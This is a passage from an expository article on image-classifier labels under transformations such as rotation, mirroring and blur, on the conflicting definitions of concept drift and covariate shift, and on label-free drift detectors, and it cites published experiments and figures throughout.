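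A classifier retrained on the turned digits could still reach 100%, since each shape has a single label. The trouble starts when someone turns only some of the images and keeps no record of which. If the turned share is q, then pictures that look like a 6 are still a tenth of the collection, but a share 1 − q of them are upright 6s and a share q are turned 9s. The best a classifier can do is to choose the more common label every time. The same holds for pictures that look like a 9, so the lowest possible error is

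$$E_{\min} = 0.2\,\min(q,\,1-q)$$

At q = 0.5 this error floor is 10%. The classifier can only guess between 6 and 9, and a larger network or longer training can't help. Recording each image's orientation would remove the floor, just as underlining the 6 and the 9 on billiard balls lets players tell them apart. Orientation is a hidden context of the kind that Widmer and Kubat described.

Wang and colleagues got the same 10% without rotating any test images. They built a network that always gives the same label to an image, its rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the mirror images of all four. It therefore has to give a 6 the same label as a 9 that looks identical when turned upside down. They compared this network with an ordinary convolutional network on upright digits, and the table shows the accuracy they measured.

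| | Printed, ordinary network | Printed, invariant network | Handwritten, ordinary network | Handwritten, invariant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 93.7% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

On printed digits, the invariant network had an error rate of 7.5%, below the calculated minimum. That minimum would hold if a rotated 9 looked exactly like a 6, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the two differ slightly in some typefaces. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, so the loss in accuracy there is only a few points. The largest loss among handwritten digits is for the 2, which resembles a 5 when flipped top to bottom.

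Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, deny that a half-turn changes these labels. They treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look similar, and point out that classifiers can tell them apart with high accuracy. On their account, the labelling function is the same for every orientation, but some orientations are less common because people rarely write digits upside down. The handwritten results fit that account fairly well, but it fails for the idealised typeface, where nothing in the image distinguishes the two digits. Lawrence and colleagues also note that, even if rotation leaves the label unchanged, orientation helps to identify a 6, and random rotation during training removes that cue.

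A statistical test in *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) accepted rotation as harmless for handwritten 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and rejected mirroring for all seven. But it tested each digit separately, so it did not compare a rotated 6 with an upright 9.

*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many handwritten digits are readable in more than one orientation. The researchers rotated the 60,000 MNIST training digits by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept a rotated copy only if a classifier assigned it to some digit with at least 0.9999 confidence. The final set had 82,483 images, so 22,483 of the 180,000 rotated copies passed, or about 12%. Many of those are 0s and 8s that are still correctly labeled. The filter also relies on a classifier's confidence, which can be high for images that no person would read the same way.

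### Copied labels and human labels

For a turned 9 that people read as a 6, the score depends on whose label counts:

| Classifier's answer | Scored against the copied label | Scored against a person's label |
|---|---|---|
| "9" | right | wrong |
| "6" | wrong | right |

Whether the copied label or the human label is correct depends on the task. If a clerk scans a form upside down, the postal service still wants the digit that the sender wrote, so the copied label is correct. If the task is to read what a picture shows, and no fact about its origin can settle the answer, the human label is the better standard. When researchers copy labels without stating the task, it is unclear what their accuracy figures mean.

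Several groups have people check whether a transformed image keeps its label, rather than assuming that it does. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), a transformed image is valid only if people give it the same label as its original. Crowd workers saw CIFAR-10 images for at most 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car, which yielded 1,574 pairs of original and transformed images. For industrial inspection images, two outside labellers first removed the plainly invalid ones, and then experts at a partner company reviewed the rest. The experts checked that a defect in the original was still visible and that the transformation had not made a sound part look defective.

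*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) estimates how much distortion people tolerate when recognising objects in images. In its experiments, 2,000 people tried to recognise cars under eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and compression. A classifier has to maintain its performance within the range that people tolerate for each change, which for frost extends to 0.91 on the paper's scale of visual change. This range is a better basis for giving a distorted image its original label than a severity level that a programmer picked by eye. But it applies to cars, and a radiologist looking for a faint mass would probably tolerate much less blur.

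Checking a random sample of altered images can make their copied labels seem more reliable than they are. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that alters test images with generative models and keeps the original labels. When people examined 300 of its images at random, only one no longer matched its label. When they examined 100 that a ResNet-18 network had misclassified, they judged only 82.7% to be valid, though this check also asked whether people could interpret the image, so it may have been stricter. An image with a wrong label usually counts as a classifier error even when the classifier is right, so wrong labels are more common among the apparent errors. An engineer investigating a drop in accuracy should therefore relabel a sample of the errors as well as a random sample of all the images.

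### Labels that depend on direction

For some classes, certain transformations change the label of every image. A mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, and an arrow rotated by 90 degrees points in a different direction. Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the classification task as well as the image. Mirroring a mammogram doesn't change the answer to "is there a tumour?", but it does change the answer to "which breast is this?"

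*MammoClean* (2025), a project to standardise mammography datasets, includes a simple rule for deciding whether an image shows a left or right breast. The rule compares the standard deviation of brightness in two equally wide strips, one along the left edge of the image and one along the right. If the left strip has the higher standard deviation, the rule labels the breast as left, and otherwise as right.

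Mirroring swaps the two strips, so the rule gives the opposite answer for every image except an exact tie. In practice, some datasets record the wrong side in the file, and in others the recorded side is correct but someone has mirrored the image. Developers also mirror all the right-breast images on purpose to give a model a uniform view, which is harmless only if nobody later reads the side from the picture.

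Mirroring an image can also make a written instruction wrong. *SIGMA* (2026) trains a model to mark which part of a photograph an edit has changed, given the original, the edited version and the editing instruction. Training mirrored half of the image pairs but left the instructions unchanged, so "remove the cup on the left" could be paired with a cup on the right. Such phrases occur in 5.728% of the samples, so about 2.9% of training samples could get a contradictory instruction. When the researchers stopped mirroring the samples with these phrases, the model's marks agreed better with human ones on both collections they tested.

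*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle solver whose developers abandoned rotation and mirroring. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. If the rule is that blocks fall down, a rotated example shows them falling sideways, which is a different rule. The developers could not tell which puzzles were safe to rotate without already knowing the rule the solver had to find.

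Astronomers can often rotate their images freely because space has no up or down. For this reason, *astromorph* (2026), a tool for sorting astronomical images by shape, uses arbitrary rotations. According to its description, however, orientation may matter when an outside axis is relevant.

### Distortions that destroy the evidence

Blur, noise and compression are often not invertible. A strong blur may turn some 3s and some 8s into the same smudge, and then there is no single earlier image T⁻¹x. The new rule is an average over all the originals x₀ that could have produced the smudge x:

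$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \sum_{x_0:\,T(x_0)=x} P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_0)\,P_{\text{old}}\big(x_0\mid T(X)=x\big)$$

If three-quarters of the originals that produce the same distorted image were 8s and a quarter were 3s, the best answer is "8", which is right 75% of the time. If the distortion turns every digit into the same grey square, each of the ten labels has a probability of 10%. The copied labels still correctly record what people wrote, but the image no longer gives any evidence for one label over another. A person would refuse to choose, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by adding a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label.

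Low accuracy on distorted images can therefore mean that the distortion has removed the evidence for the correct label or that the classifier uses that evidence badly. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that help to separate these two causes. People and three ImageNet networks were tested on twelve kinds of distortion, with 82,880 human trials. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The observer then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

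People were about as accurate as the networks when the colours changed and more accurate under every other distortion, by a large margin for quarter-turns, blur and random noise. Many of the images that the networks misclassified therefore still contained enough information for a person to identify the object in a fifth of a second. The networks' answers also became skewed towards particular categories. ResNet-152, for example, classified almost every strongly noisy image as a bottle.

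Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on the distorted images. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on, so a distorted image can contain usable information that people miss, at least when they see it only briefly. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored 11 to 14% on that noise, which is near chance, while a network trained on it scored above 70%. At least 70% of the noisy images were therefore still classifiable, and the low scores came from unfamiliarity with the noise rather than missing information. Engineers can use the same test: if a network trained on the distorted images classifies them well, the information needed to identify the label is still there. A failure to learn would not prove that the information was gone, since a better network might find it.

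Ordinary training can also distort an image so much that its label no longer fits. TrivialAugment, a popular augmentation method, picks a random transformation for each training image and applies it more aggressively than earlier methods did. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows examples in which the transformed image no longer supports its original label, and warns that training on them can make a model overconfident. One remedy is to lower the confidence of the training label as the distortion grows. For the grey square, the right target would be 10% for each digit instead of 100% for one. According to the paper, this remedy helps less when training combines several kinds of augmentation.

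Augmentation also copies existing labelling errors. If an annotator has labelled a 7 as a "1", twenty altered copies will carry the same wrong label. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) analyses this case mathematically and concludes that augmenting wrongly labelled data amplifies uncertainty, making models less stable.

### Classifiers that ignore real changes

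A classifier can also be too stable and keep its answer when the correct label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image a nuisance if a person would still give the image the same label, and semantic if not. A good classifier changes its answer after semantic changes but not after nuisance ones.

The same error can be described as reacting to a change that should not matter or as failing to react to one that should. Suppose a classifier labels a picture that looks like a 6 as a "9". It has wrongly changed its answer if we start from an ordinary 6 that it reads correctly, but wrongly kept its answer if we start from an upright 9. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the two kinds of failure differ in which image is taken as the starting point.

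Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run in reverse to see how much of an image a classifier can ignore. It was about as accurate on ImageNet as a standard ResNet-18, but it kept all the information in an image, split into the class scores and a remainder that did not affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 also produced pictures that looked like one photograph but had nearly the same scores as another. The researchers attribute this to the usual training penalty, which does not reward a network for using all the evidence for a class once part of it is enough.

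Tramèr and colleagues made smaller changes to MNIST digits that altered the true digit but kept the picture close to the original. Their program searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original look more like it. One researcher also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched ones. The table gives the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

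| Alteration | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| By program, a few pixels changed by any amount | 55% |
| By program, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| By program, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 26% |
| By hand, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 88% |

In the first row, the successful alterations changed about 26 of an image's 784 pixels on average.

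The researchers tested the images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel on a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within that limit could make the model's answer differ from the original label. The proof was correct, but it covered only the labels copied from the original images. On the 100 digits altered by program, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A model that ignored every alteration would be expected to have the same two rates of agreement with people, who gave new labels to 37% of the first group and 88% of the second.

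Efforts to make networks robust made this failure worse. On the successful few-pixel alterations, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people 80% of the time, while three models hardened against small changes agreed 38 to 58% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem partly to MNIST's centred and straightened digits. Because the digits are so uniform, even the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and a model can do well on such cues without using the digit's shape. When the researchers also hardened models against small rotations and shifts, the models agreed with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network.

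Both groups designed their images to cause errors, and a faulty scanner would rarely turn a 3 into a 5, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show that a stable prediction doesn't prove the label has stayed the same. A better measure of image similarity would not solve this problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

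## Why researchers classify the same rotation differently

Suppose someone rotates every image in a balanced set of handwritten digits by 30 degrees and copies the labels. Researchers could call this virtual drift, covariate shift or concept drift, depending on their definitions. They disagree about which probabilities to compare before and after the rotation, and about whether it matters how the images got their labels.

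### Definitions that compare P(Y|X)

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift broadly as any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y). It distinguishes real drift, a change in P(Y|X), from virtual drift, a change in P(X) alone. Its example is a program that picks out property news for someone who wants a flat. If a new editor changes the news site's writing style but the same kinds of article are relevant, the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a home and starts looking for somewhere to spend holidays, the drift is real, because different articles become relevant even though the news hasn't changed.

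A crooked scanner is like the new editor, so on this view the rotated digits are virtual drift, which is still concept drift in the broad sense. Gama and colleagues explain in a footnote that calling one type "real" doesn't mean the others aren't concept drift, a point that is easy to miss when reading later papers.

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use separate names for the two changes, so that both can apply at once. Covariate drift is any change in P(X), and class drift is any change in P(Y|X). Pure covariate drift between times t and u requires

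$$P_t(X)\neq P_u(X)\quad\text{and}\quad P_t(Y\mid X)=P_u(Y\mid X)$$

An engineer can compare images, without any labels, to show that rotating the digits changed the distribution of images. It is much harder to show that the probability of each label given an image stayed the same, because that depends on how tilted digits would have been labeled in the data from before the rotation. With Webb and colleagues' terms, the engineer can report covariate drift and leave open whether it is pure.

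Gama and colleagues also write that only real drift makes the old model obsolete. That is true of an ideal classifier, which already gives the best answer for every possible image. But Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) point out in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a trained model can do badly on new kinds of image even when the rule for labelling images is the same.

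### Whether the image or the label came first

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reach a different verdict on the rotation because they ask first what causes what. In credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the features cause the label. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the label causes the features. Each kind of shift is then defined for a particular causal direction:

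| Name | Causal direction | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | image causes label | mix of images | label probabilities for each image |
| Prior probability shift | label causes image | mix of labels | images within each class |
| Concept shift | image causes label | label probabilities for each image | mix of images |
| Concept shift | label causes image | images within each class | mix of labels |

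Prior probability shift is another name for label shift.

The blog post *Dataset Shifts* applies this scheme to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Volunteers received printed forms that specified which digit to write in each box, so the label existed before the image. Rotating the images changes what a "4" looks like, P(X|Y), but not how many 4s there are, P(Y), so the rotation is concept shift under these definitions. It can't be covariate shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues define only for problems where the image causes the label.

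The definition uses P(X|Y) because, when the label comes first, P(X|Y) describes a real process, in which a person reads "4" on a form, writes it, and a scanner records the result. P(Y|X) is calculated afterwards with Bayes' rule and doesn't describe such a process. The rotation changes how the images are made, and P(X|Y) reflects that change directly.

The drawback of this definition is that swapping three class names also counts as concept shift, because in a balanced dataset it changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y). The same term then covers changes whether or not they make old labels wrong.

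The classification also depends on how the dataset was made. Suppose that instead of handing out forms, the collectors had gathered scraps of handwriting and paid someone to label each one. The label would then depend on the image, and rotating the same images would be covariate shift, provided that annotators read tilted digits as they read upright ones. A digit on an envelope can have both kinds of label, the digit the sender meant to write and the digit a clerk later read.

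Webb and colleagues doubt that the causal condition is worth having. They argue that in many real tasks, some features influence the class, some are influenced by it, and others share a cause with it. Many learning programs use only the correlations anyway. *Dataset Shifts* accepts the causal definitions but concedes that the true causal direction is probably very hard to determine from the outside.

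Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to end the confusion over terms in their 2012 paper. They had found published definitions of covariate shift that contradicted each other, including one by Cieslak and Chawla in which P(Y|X) changes. Chawla also co-wrote the 2012 paper, which uses a definition in which P(Y|X) stays the same.

### When transformed images land on another class

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention shifts in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, but set them aside as rarer than other shifts and currently impossible to solve. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Souza, dos Reis and colleagues see no reason to think such shifts are rare, because one simple transformation of the features is enough to cause them.

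In an illustration by Souza and colleagues, each object has a single feature value and belongs to one of two classes, c₁ or c₂. The drift raises every value by two units. No object changes class, but about half of c₁ now lies where about half of c₂ used to lie. A value that used to indicate c₂ may now indicate c₁, so P(Y|X) has changed. They call this temporal overlap, because the classes overlap only if we ignore when each object was measured. P(X|Y) has changed while P(Y) has not, so the same drift also meets the definition of concept shift for problems in which the label causes the features.

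Something similar can happen with rotated digits, depending on what we take X to be. If X is the pixels, the classes overlap little, because a 4 tilted by 30 degrees doesn't look like an upright digit of another class. If X is an embedding, they may overlap a lot. In the earlier invented example, the network recorded only the amounts of vertical and diagonal stroke, so a tilted 1 could produce the same two numbers that an upright 7 used to, and the correct label for those numbers may now be "1" instead of "7".

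The labelling rule for an embedding is an average of the rules for the images that produce it, so it can change when the mix of those images changes, even if the rule for each image stays the same. Virtual drift in the pixels can therefore be real drift in the embedding. An engineer who reports that "P(Y|X) changed" needs to specify whether X is the pixels or the embedding.

A choice of features can also remove a shift. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, imagines a digit collection in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images, though it is unrelated to the digit. If that pixel is the only difference, ignoring it removes the shift. Similarly, features that were perfectly invariant to rotation would have the same distribution before and after the 30-degree turn, so there would be no drift in them to classify. Corfield adds that matching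 distributions can't be the only goal, because a function that sends every image to the same point makes any two datasets match but can't tell digits apart.

### Benchmarks that count altered images as concept drift

These differences affect what researchers build and test. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, study networks that learn a few classes at a time and meet some of the earlier classes again later. They write 𝒟ⱼ(c) for the distribution of class c when the network first learned it, in task j, and 𝒟ᵢ(c) for its distribution in a later task i. The class has undergone concept drift if

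$$\mathcal D_i(c)\neq \mathcal D_j(c)$$

In their illustration, a network learns to separate kittens from adult dogs. Later it has to separate adult cats from puppies. The names "cat" and "dog" still apply, but the network has to move the boundary between them. Under this definition, digits rotated by 30 degrees have undergone concept drift.

Ashrafee and colleagues, who include Krawczyk, criticise a 2021 paper by Korycki and Krawczyk for treating concept drift solely as a change of labels. They argue that in many real settings, such as driving or ecological monitoring, the labels stay the same while noise, light or weather alters the images. They are surely right about what happens to the images, but that doesn't settle what to call it. Gama and colleagues would accept the same facts and classify most such changes as virtual drift.

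To test their method, Ashrafee and colleagues made new versions of four image collections: Fashion-MNIST-CD, CIFAR10-CD, CIFAR100-CD and Tiny-ImageNet-CD, where "CD" stands for concept drift. In these versions, earlier classes return with their images transformed at the highest severity. The transformations come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who made ImageNet-C, so the same kind of blurred photograph can be a robustness test in one paper and concept drift in another.

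A reader who takes "concept drift" to mean a change in P(Y|X) could easily misread results on CIFAR10-CD. Success there is evidence that a method copes with altered images, but not that it would cope with permuted class names, the change that *Drift-to-Action Controllers* calls concept drift.

The definition also shapes the method. When a detector flags a class, the program deletes its stored examples of that class and replaces them with newly labelled ones. This removes wrong labels after a name swap, but after a rotation it deletes correctly labelled upright examples, which would be useful if upright digits came back. Ashrafee and colleagues prove that full replacement is best, but they score each training step by how closely it matches the step that the new images alone would produce. Old examples that move the step in another direction count as interference, whether or not their labels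 are correct. That is reasonable if the old appearance will not return, which is how the paper describes drift.

### Deterministic labels

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* is one textbook attempt to reconcile the definitions. It says that if the label is deterministic, meaning each image has only one possible label, the covariate-shift assumption holds "even when y causes x". If so, it might not matter that the MNIST labels came first.

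The textbook makes this remark about label shift, where it holds because making a class more common doesn't change the label of an image that could have come from only one class.

The argument relies on the images within each class staying the same, but a rotation changes them. Having exactly one label for every image doesn't guarantee that P(Y|X) stays the same, because swapping three class names changes the labeling rule and still leaves one label per image. A rotation leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only if a single function gives the correct label of every digit, upright or tilted, both before and after. If we assume such a function, the equation for covariate shift holds whether the label or the image came first. Moreno-Torres and colleagues could accept the equation and still call the rotation concept shift, because P(X|Y) has changed.

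The textbook doesn't strictly separate covariate shift from concept shift. It treats a change from photographs of cats and dogs to cartoons of them as covariate shift, but lists the slow wear of traffic camera lenses among its examples of gradual concept shift, although a worn lens mostly blurs the image without changing its correct label. It may group lens wear with the other examples because it recommends continuing to train the existing network on new data in all of these cases.

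### A hidden scene behind the image

A more promising approach from medical imaging researchers adds a third variable. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), X is the image, Y is what the model should predict, and Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), for example because of a new scanner or a different resolution. It can occur whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y|X), including changes in class definitions. Manifestation shift is a change in P(Z|Y), such as when a disease begins to affect the body differently.

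For the digits, let Z be the ink on the paper. If a crooked scanner tilts the images by 30 degrees, the ink is the same and only P(X|Z) has changed, so this is acquisition shift. If people start to write with a 30-degree slope, the ink itself changes, so this is manifestation shift. The two causes could produce indistinguishable images, but straightening the scanner would correct only the acquisition shift. This scheme classifies a swap of three names as annotation shift, which separates it from the rotation. The definition used by Ashrafee and colleagues does not separate the two.

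Dombrowski and colleagues describe acquisition shift as a change in a function f, where x = f(z) and the label depends on z. They classify it as covariate shift because a change in f affects x. But they also define covariate shift as leaving P(Y|X) unchanged, and a change in f can alter P(Y|X).

In a hypothetical example, the true density z of some tissue is between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "dense" if z is above 0.5. The old scanner reports x = z, and the new one reports x = z + 0.2. A reading of 0.6 used to mean "dense", but now it comes from tissue with a density of 0.4, which is not dense. The rule that connects tissue to label is the same, but P(Y|X) has changed for every reading above 0.5 and up to 0.7. Souza and colleagues describe this overlap.

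If the new scanner instead reports x = z + 2, all its readings lie between 2 and 3, where the old scanner produced none, so no old reading gets a different label. The 30-degree rotation is closer to this case, since most tilted digits match no upright one. The table applies each definition to both changes. An asterisk marks a result that assumes P(Y|X) is unchanged for tilted digits.

| Definitions | Digits rotated by 30° | Three names swapped |
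|---|---|---|
| Gama and colleagues | virtual drift* | real drift |
| Webb and colleagues | pure covariate drift* | pure class drift |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues, label came first | concept shift | concept shift |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues, image came first | covariate shift* | concept shift |
| Ashrafee and colleagues | concept drift | concept drift |
| *Causality matters in medical imaging* | acquisition shift | annotation shift |

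### What "unchanged" means for images that are new

The assumption behind the asterisks is odd. By definition, the old labelling rule is

$$P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If the old data could never have produced image x, P_old(Y|X = x) is zero divided by zero. We can assign it any value, because no prediction about the old data depends on it. We can therefore test whether P_new(Y|X) = P_old(Y|X) only on images that both datasets can produce, where their supports overlap.

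Suppose someone rotates every digit by 30 degrees and also swaps the labels of three digits. Assume for simplicity that no rotated image matches an upright one. Then no image in the old dataset has a new label, and a single function can fit all the data from before and after the change by using the old labels for upright digits and the new labels for rotated ones. Based on the images and labels alone, the combined change therefore qualifies as pure covariate drift as much as the rotation by itself does.

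Hardly anyone would accept that. We would say that the names changed, because we assume a tilted 3 was already a "3" before any appeared in the data. That assumption may well be correct, but we didn't get it from the old images and their labels.

Corfield connects this kind of problem to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things first observed before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen before t is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that emeralds first observed from t onward will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. The function that switches names for tilted digits plays the same role in digit recognition as "grue" does in Goodman's puzzle.

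Goodman argued that we extend words like "green" to new cases because they have a long record of success in our language. Corfield thinks we also rely on background knowledge. We know enough about minerals and light to see no conceivable connection between an emerald's colour and the date someone first looked at it. Corfield gives a similar example for digits, where programmers have built into learning methods the knowledge that small shifts, small rotations and slightly thicker lines leave the number the same. How large these changes can be before the number changes depends on how people read digits.

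An engineer can use evidence from outside the old dataset to support the assumption that the rule is unchanged. The printed form shows what the volunteer was asked to write. Readers can label a sample of tilted digits, and a technician may know that the scanner slipped. This evidence justifies the assumption, though strictly it supports a claim about people's intentions, their reading habits or the equipment.

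The problem is a matter of degree. People's handwriting slopes, so some tilted 1s and 0s resemble images in the old collection, and the rule can be checked there. Even without a rotation, a new image almost never matches an old one pixel for pixel, so we have to assume that similar pictures deserve the same label. Corfield notes that if we counted the time and place of observation as inputs, all learning would involve covariate shift. The assumption is small enough to leave unstated for a new upright 4, larger for a 4 tilted by 30 degrees, and larger still for a mosaic or a cartoon.

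A slow change leaves more evidence. If the scanner turns by one degree a week, each week's digits closely resemble the previous week's, and an engineer can check whether similar images still get the same labels. Souza and colleagues point out that incremental changes in a data stream can be traced in this way. But agreement from week to week doesn't guarantee agreement over the whole period. In a collection of only 6s and 9s with copied labels, the labels never conflict between neighbouring weeks, yet after 180 weeks each shape that looks like a 6 has the label "9". Someone who compared only the first and last weeks would conclude that the two names had been swapped. They would need the weeks in between to see that the images had turned.

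## What monitors miss when they see only images or only errors

Correct labels usually reach an engineer later than the images do, if they arrive at all. Solozobov (2026) says in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that labels take 30 to 180 days for a suspected card fraud and 12 to 36 months for a consumer loan. Many drift detectors therefore compare new inputs with old ones and use no labels. Others count the classifier's errors once labels arrive. For the digits, comparing images can reveal the rotation but never the swapped names. Counting errors reveals that something changed in both cases, but not which change occurred.

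### Comparing new images with old ones

Even a small image of a handwritten digit can have 784 pixels, and statistical tests that compare two samples tend to lose power as the number of measurements per item grows. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) studies methods that first reduce each image to a few numbers and then apply a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the old and new numbers.

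The reductions tested included principal components analysis, which keeps the 32 combinations of pixels that vary most across the training images, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 32 numbers. One version of the autoencoder was untrained, with random parameters. The reduction that needs the least extra work reuses the classifier already in service and represents each digit by the probabilities the classifier gives to the ten labels.

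With ten numbers per image, the engineer can run ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. For class k, let F_old,k(z) be the share of old images to which the classifier gives that class a probability of at most z, and define F_new,k(z) in the same way for the new images. The test measures the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D_k = \max_z \big|F_{\text{old},k}(z)-F_{\text{new},k}(z)\big|$$

The alarm sounds if any of the ten gaps is too large to put down to chance. Ten tests give ten opportunities for a false alarm, so each uses a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 (the Bonferroni correction). A gap has to reach about 0.24 with 100 images in each sample, but only about 0.024 with 10,000, so a large sample can set off the alarm over a difference that hardly matters.

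Rabanser and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which tests all the numbers together by checking whether images are more similar to others in their own sample than to those in the other sample.

Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new. The engineer labels each image "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 200 test images, an accuracy above about 57% would be significant at the 5% level.

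The researchers applied these methods to MNIST and to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated several kinds of change, such as noise, missing examples of one class, and combinations of rotation, shift and zoom. They usually altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of runs, across all these changes, in which each method raised an alarm.

| Reduction and test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
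|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's top label only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder, joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Principal components, separate tests | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old-against-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's own probabilities did best overall and require no extra computation. Reducing them to the top label discarded much of the signal. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly on small samples, probably because it has to learn the difference from half of the few images available.

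For rotation, shift and zoom, the test on the classifier's probabilities gave these detection rates:

| Strength of change | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10° rotation, 5% shift, 10% zoom) | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium (40°, 20%, 20%) | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large (90°, 40%, 40%) | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

These rates pool the two image collections and include runs in which only a tenth of the images had changed. A crooked scanner that tilts every digit should therefore be easier to detect than the table suggests. The experiments also can't isolate the effect of rotation because they combined it with shifts and zooms.

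A classifier's output probabilities leave out much of what the network computed. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far the activity in one of the network's layers is from the average activity for each class in training. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on these distances detected covariate shift better than the same tests on the output probabilities, often by a wide margin.

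### Alarms without harm

A detected change in the images may not reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, with 0 to 175 degrees as the old data and 180 to 355 degrees as the new. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be alike. Many of the images that stood out were 6s, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. However, a medium-strength combination of rotation, shift and zoom on MNIST did reduce accuracy.

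The researchers needed labels to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, so they obtained correct labels for the images that the classifier separating old images from new ones most confidently classified as new. They then checked the original classifier's accuracy on those images alone. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images in the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. Because these are the images least like the old ones, accuracy on them could be well below accuracy on the whole stream if only a few images have changed.

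Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, compared seven label-free detectors on eleven real data streams. Only one stream had both known change points and stable stretches between them, which the researchers needed in order to count misses and false alarms. It contains measurements of insects' wingbeats, which Souza and colleagues had recorded in a trap while altering the temperature. Lukats and colleagues ranked the detectors on this stream by

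$$\text{mean time ratio} = \frac{\text{mean time between false alarms}}{\text{mean time to detection}}\times(1-\text{share of changes missed})$$

The clear winner was D3, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new. Its best configuration needed about 92 observations to detect a change and gave a false alarm about every 20,700 observations, but it missed 60% of the changes. The runner-up, which runs a Bayesian test on each feature, missed none but gave a false alarm about every 4,900 observations. An engineer who needs to catch every change might well prefer the runner-up.

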